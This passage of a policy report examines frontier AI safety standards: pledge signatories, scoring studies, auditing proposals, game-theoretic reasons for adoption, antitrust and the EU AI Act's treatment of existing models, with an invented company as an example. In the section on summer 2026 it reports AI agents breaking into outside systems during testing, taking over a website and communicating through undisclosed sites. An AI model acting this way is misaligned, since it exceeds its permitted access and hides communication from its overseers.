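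A developer could follow the general standards carefully and still concentrate on the wrong risks. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which could mean the company's own commercial objectives, whereas ISO 14971 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. *AI Cards* (2024) notes that ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk without relating it to possible harm to individuals, and that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient for the AI Act.

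The EU code combines features of both. It has capability tiers like those in company frameworks and also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. But it accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", so a company could meet this requirement without making its estimate much more precise.

### A worked example

The table below applies a gap analysis to Harrow Lane AI, the invented company that updates its chat model every six weeks. In this example, the company has signed the code's safety and security chapter, its model is advanced enough for the chapter to apply, and each release is materially more capable than the last. Of the 30 working days in each six-week cycle, Harrow Lane now spends 20 on training, five on testing and five on preparing the launch.

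| Requirement | Current practice | Gap | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the AI Office a model report by the day of release (document) | Publishes a short safety summary after launch | No explanation of why the risks are acceptable, and no sample outputs | About five days of writing, mostly during testing |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days (procedure) | Engineers log and fix faults | Nobody decides which faults are serious incidents or contacts the AI Office | None for most releases, but staff must be on call |
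| Test the model thoroughly, usually for at least 20 working days (measurement) | Runs automated tests for five days | 15 more days of testing, and experts in each risk | Each release takes three weeks longer |
| Have outside evaluators test the model (measurement) | Uses only its own staff | No evaluators, contracts or secure access | About a month to find evaluators the first time; later tests run alongside the company's own |
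| Proceed only if the risks are acceptable (condition) | The product team decides | No criteria for acceptable risk, and nobody outside the team who can hold a release | None if the model passes; a delay of unknown length if it fails |

Testing causes most of the regular delay, extending the cycle from 30 working days to 45, or nine weeks. Harrow Lane could still release a model every six weeks if it trained the next one while testing the last. Each model would reach customers three weeks later than it does now, and the company would need enough staff and computing power to do both at once. But if the evaluators found a serious problem in one model, the engineers might already have carried it over into the next.

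Smaller updates would cause less delay, since the company does not have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. If Harrow Lane only corrected spelling mistakes in the model's menus, it could keep to six weeks. The November update, which the product team classed as minor, would have taken longer because it let the model browse the web and run code. The EU code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can undermine an earlier safety assessment, so the company would have had to complete a new assessment and update its report before releasing the update.

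## Which standards have the large developers adopted, and do they keep them?

Between 2023 and 2026, large AI developers signed five main sets of safety commitments. The table shows which of twelve companies signed each set, though signing does not mean that a company has put the commitments into practice.

| Company | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | White House Accord (September 2026) | Paris call (November 2026) |
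|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but attended the meeting | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apple | Yes, in July 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but attended the meeting | Yes |
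| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, after the summit | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five. Google signed everything except the Paris call, and Microsoft everything except the Accord.

Seven companies, including Inflection, signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight more signed in September, including Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The Seoul commitments attracted more companies from outside the United States and Europe, such as Samsung, Naver, G42 and Zhipu AI.

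Meta declined to sign the EU code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). xAI signed one of the three chapters, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, but the large developers that signed at the start, such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI, were still listed.

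A sixth pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in December 2026. It sets out ten principles for "human-centred" AI development, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, press reports credited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, with drafting it. The one-page document describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

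1. The company has internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
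4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

Banks and other public companies have similar arrangements. But the Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could therefore choose its own auditor, pay for the audit and keep the report private.

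The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials met the signatories and the White House announced several milestones. SpaceX attended for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. These controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.

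The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord.

A company could meet all of these dates without completing an audit. It would have to hire the auditor a month before it needed minimum standards for the controls the auditor would check. OpenAI already has agreements with four outside evaluators, so it may need to do little more to meet the December milestone on auditors.

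### The Paris call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Five of the companies are in the table, and the other five are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

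The declaration remained open to new signatures, and the published lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

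Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut down any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. The phrase "within their control" matters for a company such as Mistral AI, which lets people download its models and run them on their own computers.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that already works with evaluators can keep this promise without changing anything. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration does commit its signatories to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish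 their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are the oldest of the five, so companies have had the most time to act on them. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agreed to do the following:

- test models with internal and external red teams
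- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what models can and cannot do
- carry out research on risks to society
- use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer

The promises about particular models cover only new models that are more powerful than the company's own best. The original version, which seven companies signed in July 2023, covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that was behind its competitors could release a new model that those promises didn't cover.

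*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on how well they had carried out the eight commitments. The paper divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each using wording from the original text. For instance, the commitment on AI-generated content became four indicators: reliable marking of audio, reliable marking of images and video, a tool for checking whether the company's system made a given item, and work with others on a technical framework.

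The researchers searched company blogs, technical reports, policies and other documents published by the end of 2024. They gave a company one point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. They did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis, so each company largely controlled the evidence for its score.

The average score was 54% in the published paper, although the abstract on the journal's website gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the other companies had signed at least fifteen months before it.

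The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. This doesn't show that membership made them safer. The commitments include establishing or joining a forum for sharing safety practices, so members had an advantage on at least one indicator. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, perhaps because they were already meeting more of the commitments.

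Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, scoring 17% on average. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, while the other eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and IBM, scored zero.

The companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Some of the 16 largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect, and others may have kept their security measures secret. The signatories had promised to publish reports on their models, but not on how they carried out the other commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require such a report, perhaps after six months. The report would also help show whether companies had changed anything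 because of their promise.

### How frontier safety frameworks compare with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks, published after the Seoul summit, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

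Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the highest-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score using the best practice of each peer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
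| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, at 55 percentage points. Companies can copy much of their governance from other industries, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of frontier models may not exist yet. Appointing a senior risk officer, for example, requires no scientific discovery, but the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit.

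The 54% figure shows that at least one company has put each practice in writing. It does not prove that a single company could carry out all of them at once, and a smaller developer might struggle to meet the combined cost. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

No framework scored above 34% in this comparison, yet OpenAI scored 83% against the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues compared companies with what they had promised, while Stelling and colleagues compared them with practice in industries that have managed serious risks for decades, so a developer can keep most of its promises and still fall far short of those industries.

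Frameworks often leave the most important decisions open. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and it can be unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

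### Commitments that weakened

Companies can also rewrite a commitment before they have to act on it. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made frameworks less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. Some changes may be reasonable. For example, a company might replace a threshold after learning that its test did not measure the danger well. But if it publishes neither a list of changes nor its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has improved the commitment or weakened it.

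The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, found similar changes in its AI Safety Index. According to a Korean news report, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026), the latest edition, published in July 2026, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. The institute warned that such changes could pressure other companies to lower their standards too.

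Several companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their technology, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A ban on military use is different from a limit on dangerous capabilities, but in both cases the company could change its own rule.

For the index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI each received an F. No company earned an A in any area. The reviewers considered all nine companies' efforts to address existential threats, such as those from human-level AI, "entirely inadequate".

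The reviewers used public information and a survey of the companies, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI did not answer. Three of those four received an F, so their grades may partly reflect a lack of information. Mistral AI objected that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models for people to download and modify. A company that does this cannot monitor every use of its models, but it can test them before release and publish the results.

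### What public documents miss

Both scoring studies depend on what companies publish, which can make a company look less careful than it is. Describing security measures in detail might help an attacker, and a company may not be free to publish information it has shared with a government. Some government testing is also confidential. *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for voluntary testing of frontier models before release, but planned to share the details only with selected companies. A company could take part in demanding tests under such a framework and earn no points for them in a study that relied on public documents.

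Public documents can also make a company look more careful than it is. Wang and colleagues could confirm that a company described a safety measure, but not that its staff used it. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was, and they caution that commitments may not reflect actual practice. Harrow Lane AI would have earned credit for its test procedure even though its engineers skipped the tests in November.

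A company could therefore raise its score by writing a better framework without making its models safer. It could also improve its testing and keep the same score if it didn't update its framework.

### What an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts check what AI companies do out of public view. These auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a model can cause harm before its release.

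The proposed audits would require access to private information, including the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Computing records, for example, could show how much testing a company did, and meeting minutes could show whether managers overruled a safety team. Auditors could also inspect how the company protects its model weights, the subject on which its public documents are least informative. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

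At Harrow Lane, an auditor with this access could list every change to the model and check which ones led to safety tests. The November update would stand out because it led to none. The auditor could then ask the product team why it classed the change as minor, and check whether anyone outside the team reviewed that decision.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An October finding about Harrow Lane's model would have been unreliable after the November update. They therefore propose automated monitoring of parts that change quickly, further reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic reviews of things that change more slowly, such as governance.

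They also address some questions that the White House Accord leaves its signatories to settle with the auditors they hire. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public could see a summary or redacted version.

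Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 involves more access to private information, less reliance on what the company tells the auditor and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

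Even the lower levels face practical obstacles. The field needs many more qualified auditors, and according to the proposal, audits could become a "checkbox exercise" if auditing grows quickly without high standards. The proposal's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which carry out evaluations or product testing, so some of them have a professional interest in the growth of auditing. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, so a developer that hid important records might still pass an audit at a lower level.

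## Why do developers accept some requirements and resist others?

Large developers kept some of their 2023 promises much better than others, and most have signed some but not all of the later pledges. Five influences help explain these choices: how much extra work or expense a requirement adds to existing practice, whether the developer itself benefits, what customers and insurers demand, the threat of law or liability, and what rivals do. Several usually act at once, so it is often hard to tell which one led to a particular choice.

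### Cost and the developer's own gain

A company has little to change if it already does most of what a requirement involves. According to AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, all six signatories of the White House Accord already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. That may overstate the case, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies zero for internal audit. But the Accord's terms were mild enough for Meta and Nvidia to sign, even though their heads had publicly opposed new controls. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had called for binding controls, also signed.

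OpenAI's support for four California bills in September 2026 also fits this explanation. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 creates a way to designate independent evaluators but does not itself require developers to hire them. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and AB 1864 regulates companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it. Only SB 1119 puts duties directly on chatbot companies, and it would require risk assessments and independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots. The legislature had already sent all four bills to the governor, who signed two of them on the day OpenAI announced its support.

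Cost explains less about what OpenAI wanted from Congress. Its requests included "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such a gate could hold back a model that OpenAI was ready to sell. However, OpenAI did not name a federal bill, so it had not yet committed to any specific test.

Companies that refuse a standard often cite its burden. When Meta declined to sign the EU code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach. Copyright duties can affect which data a developer may train on, which is harder to change than a test procedure.

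A developer has more reason to meet a requirement that benefits the developer itself. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who reported flaws. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether.

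These programmes changed practice, but mainly where the companies stood to gain. A software flaw can expose a company's secrets and its customers' data, whereas a jailbreak may harm people who have never used the product. The companies may also have excluded jailbreaks because they are common and would be expensive to pay for. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that even a programme with these gaps arguably fulfilled it.

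### Customers and insurers

Developers have a commercial reason to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification because business customers can refuse to buy from those that lack it. Governments are also customers. In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios (2026) that AI companies needed light regulation and government contracts, while the government needed AI systems. A government could therefore make safety testing a condition of a contract, although it has less bargaining power if it depends on the same few suppliers.

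Customers do not always want more caution. In September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products, arguing that an agreement to slow AI development would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Subscribers notice when a model is delayed, but they may never learn that extra testing prevented an accident.

An insurer could influence a developer by charging more or refusing cover unless the developer met a standard. There is less public evidence of this among frontier developers. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and frontier models have little claims history.

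### The threat of law and the break-ins of summer 2026

Developers' positions on regulation have changed with the political climate. In March 2025, early in President Trump's second term, Axios (2025) reported that the leading companies had moved from asking for regulation to stressing growth and competition with China. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for mandatory rules.

Between those dates, AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI wanted California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had once opposed this law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

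OpenAI already supported some AI legislation before the attack on Hugging Face, so its change in position was less sudden than it looked. By late June, its *public policy agenda* backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which emphasise transparency and public reporting. After the attack, OpenAI asked for stronger requirements.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also announced OpenAI's support for the California bills, including some it had not endorsed before. OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

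Reuters had also reported that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. The agents had taken over a German website in the spring, and company officials had known for weeks without saying so publicly. On the day of Lehane's post, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system during testing.

Anthropic had asked for binding rules before the incidents became public, so they do not explain its position. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. He wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

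Neither company was facing a strict new federal law either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Liability was a more immediate threat. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the investigation had been under way for weeks and concerned how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents.

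Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had reason to reassure investors. Their statements alone cannot show how much each motive mattered. A company can call for a law without changing how it tests or releases a model, so doing so does not count as adoption, even on paper.

### What rivals do

Developers may publish similar safety frameworks because they copy one another, but *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) notes that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. A statement signed in July 2026 by senior employees of several leading AI companies is better evidence of rivals' influence. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal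 agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. Two companies, A and B, each earn 10 when neither adopts a standard. Adopting the standard means that a company changes its practices, such as by testing every model for three more weeks.

- Adopting costs the adopter 2.
- A company that adopts alone also loses 3 to its rival, which releases models sooner and wins some of its customers.
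- Each adopter lowers accident losses by 2 for both companies, because an accident at one can damage trust in both.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A earns 12, B earns 12 | A earns 7, B earns 15 |
| **A does not adopt** | A earns 15, B earns 7 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If both adopt, each pays 2 and saves 4 through fewer accidents, so each earns 10 − 2 + 4 = 12. If only A adopts, A earns 10 − 2 − 3 + 2 = 7, while B earns 10 + 3 + 2 = 15.

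If developer B adopts the requirement, developer A earns 12 by adopting it too and 15 by not adopting it. If B does not adopt it, A earns 7 by adopting it and 10 by not adopting it. A earns 3 more by not adopting in both cases, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither adopts and each earns 10, although both would prefer the 12 they would earn if both adopted.

The main obstacle here is lost business rather than the direct cost of the standard. Adopting the standard costs a company 2 but also saves it 2 through its own effect on accidents, so its net disadvantage is the 3 it loses in business. Even if the standard cost nothing, a company would still gain 1 by not adopting it.

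A penalty of more than 3 for not adopting the standard makes adopting more profitable. With a penalty of 4, a company that does not adopt earns 11 instead of 15 if its rival adopts, and 6 instead of 10 if its rival does not. A company that adopts earns 12 and 7 in those cases, so adopting is better whatever its rival does. Losing 4 in business from customers who insist on the standard would have the same effect. If regulators catch only half of violations, the penalty has to be more than 6. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may therefore be too low for a large developer, which could lose more than that by delaying a release.

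Companies also release models repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier. If A drops the standard, it gains 3 once. But if B then drops it too, A earns 10 instead of 12 in every later round, so after two rounds it has lost more than it gained. This can deter A only if B can tell whether A still follows the standard, which public documents often don't show.

A third company that doesn't adopt the standard can leave A and B worse off for adopting it. If it takes 3 in business from each, they each earn 9, less than the 10 they earned without the standard. This helps explain why companies that support strict rules want them to cover competitors, including foreign ones. OpenAI said that "compatible international standards will be necessary", according to The Business Times.

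### Clauses that depend on a rival's conduct

Some frameworks let a developer relax a safeguard if a rival goes without it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this if another developer releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The policy Anthropic used in 2025 had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate.

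The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves less when people can easily avoid it. If anyone can get help with malware from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by refusing to help, but may still lose customers.

In the game, a clause like this could even encourage adoption. Suppose A and B both adopt, and each promises to drop the standard if the other does. If A drops it, B follows, and A earns 10 instead of 15. A is better off keeping the standard and earning 12. OpenAI's clause is a weaker threat because the company promises to remain more careful than its rival.

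One careless developer could lead several others to relax their safeguards, which would be another cause of what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Each company also decides for itself whether the conditions in its clause have been met, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Do strict rules protect incumbents?

Many critics accuse the large developers of wanting rules that smaller companies cannot afford. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. An incumbent with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the rule, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. If the start-up closes and $8 million of its revenue moves to the incumbent, the incumbent is $3 million better off after paying for the rule, before the cost of serving its new customers.

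The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Anthropic, arguing that a ten-person start-up could not staff or even understand the complex compliance rules that Amodei favours. AI Central applies the same charge to the White House Accord, which suggests that its measures may later become law. If they do, the signatories would have helped write rules that they already met. Critics of SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, fear that developers of open models could have little say in the standards, according to Li.

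FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson raised the same concern in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

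A month earlier, he had called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because if entering the market is becoming cheaper, incumbents have more to gain from a rule that makes it expensive again.

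Safety rules can exempt small companies to answer the objection that such rules put them at a disadvantage. SB 53 applies its framework requirement only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Diario TI reports that OpenAI wants national duties to fall on a small group of well-resourced frontier developers, and not on start-ups, small developers or researchers. OpenAI's proposal would answer much of the objection if the threshold depended on revenue. A threshold based only on a model's capabilities would protect fewer small companies over time, because more of them could reach it as costs fell.

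Governments and industry bodies can also reduce the cost of complying by providing shared tools. If $4 million of the $5 million in the example goes to developing tests, and a public body provides those tests free, the start-up pays $1 million. That is still a tenth of its revenue, but the company may survive. California's AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors before 2029, which could make it easier for small developers to find a qualified auditor. Shared tools help less when a rule conflicts with the way a company releases its models. For example, a duty to monitor use would conflict with releasing models for download.

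OpenAI opposed SB 53 at first, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed a new regulator. If strict rules reliably helped incumbents, the largest companies would be expected to support them, so this opposition counts against a common plan among incumbents to back such rules. Individual companies could still benefit, though. A developer might gain a good deal from losing a competitor, while Nvidia would gain little from having fewer AI developers because it sells chips to many of them.

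A rule can both reduce a real danger and help incumbents. Looking at whom a proposal covers and what it costs them is a more useful way to judge it than guessing at its supporters' motives.

### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

The companies in the game could each earn 12 if they agreed to adopt the standard together. US antitrust law limits such agreements because competitors can use them to raise prices or offer customers less. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent developers from coordinating a pause.

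On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. He wanted the government to mediate their discussions, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. But Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

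Six days later, the four subscribers sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the public statements of 12 September formed an illegal agreement, and that the coordination began with the employees' statement in July. They object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani reports, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

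The plaintiffs' distinction creates a problem for the developers. In the game, a company that slows down alone sees its payoff fall from 10 to 7. Both companies would get 12 if they agreed to slow down together, but the plaintiffs challenge that kind of agreement. A law requiring both to slow down would also give each company 12, without any agreement between them.

Some safety cooperation may already be legal. Antitrust experts told Reuters that existing doctrines let companies coordinate to prevent catastrophic risks, and several cited an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. The Indian Express reported that Lehane also saw no need for an antitrust waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety. Sharing a warning about a security flaw is easier to defend than agreeing when to release the next model, because the warning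 does not reduce what customers can buy.

The court has not yet decided whether the four companies made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration and separate itself from the case, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case in a procedural ruling.

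## What happens to models already in use when a new standard arrives?

A law can bind every developer at once, but it still has to deal with the models they are already selling. Customers have built products on those models, and the developer may no longer have full records of how it trained them. A rule-maker has five basic choices:

- **Exempt existing products.** Older products stay under the old rules for as long as people use them, an arrangement known as grandfathering. Nobody has to redo finished work, but products that fall short of the new standard may stay in use for years.
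- **Exempt them until they change significantly.** The developer keeps the exemption while it leaves the design alone. Someone then has to decide which changes are significant, and the developer has a reason to avoid changes, including ones that would make the product safer.
- **Give them a later date.** Older products have to comply eventually, and the developer gets time to do the work.
- **Require a retrofit.** The developer has to alter the product itself, for example by retraining a model or adding a filter to it.
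- **Require a justification for each product.** The developer examines each older product and explains in writing why people can safely go on using it. This is only as strict as the person who reads the explanation.

A developer's options depend on how a model reaches its users. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

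### How the AI Act combines the choices

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act sets different rules for different kinds of older product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article in July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Recruitment, education and similar uses had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, nine days after the regulation was published. Legislators blamed the postponement on late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

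**High-risk systems** already on the market when the rules start are exempt from the Act unless they later undergo "significant changes" in their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

The postponement also widened this exemption. The original Act (European Union, 2024) exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The amended article uses the new start dates instead, so a hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 now qualifies. The cut-off for AI in regulated products is now two years later.

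The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a company that sells one copy before the cut-off can keep selling that design afterwards without further certification. This suits a manufacturer that makes many copies of the same machine, but it works less well for software that changes every few weeks. It also gives companies a reason to launch before the cut-off and then freeze the design.

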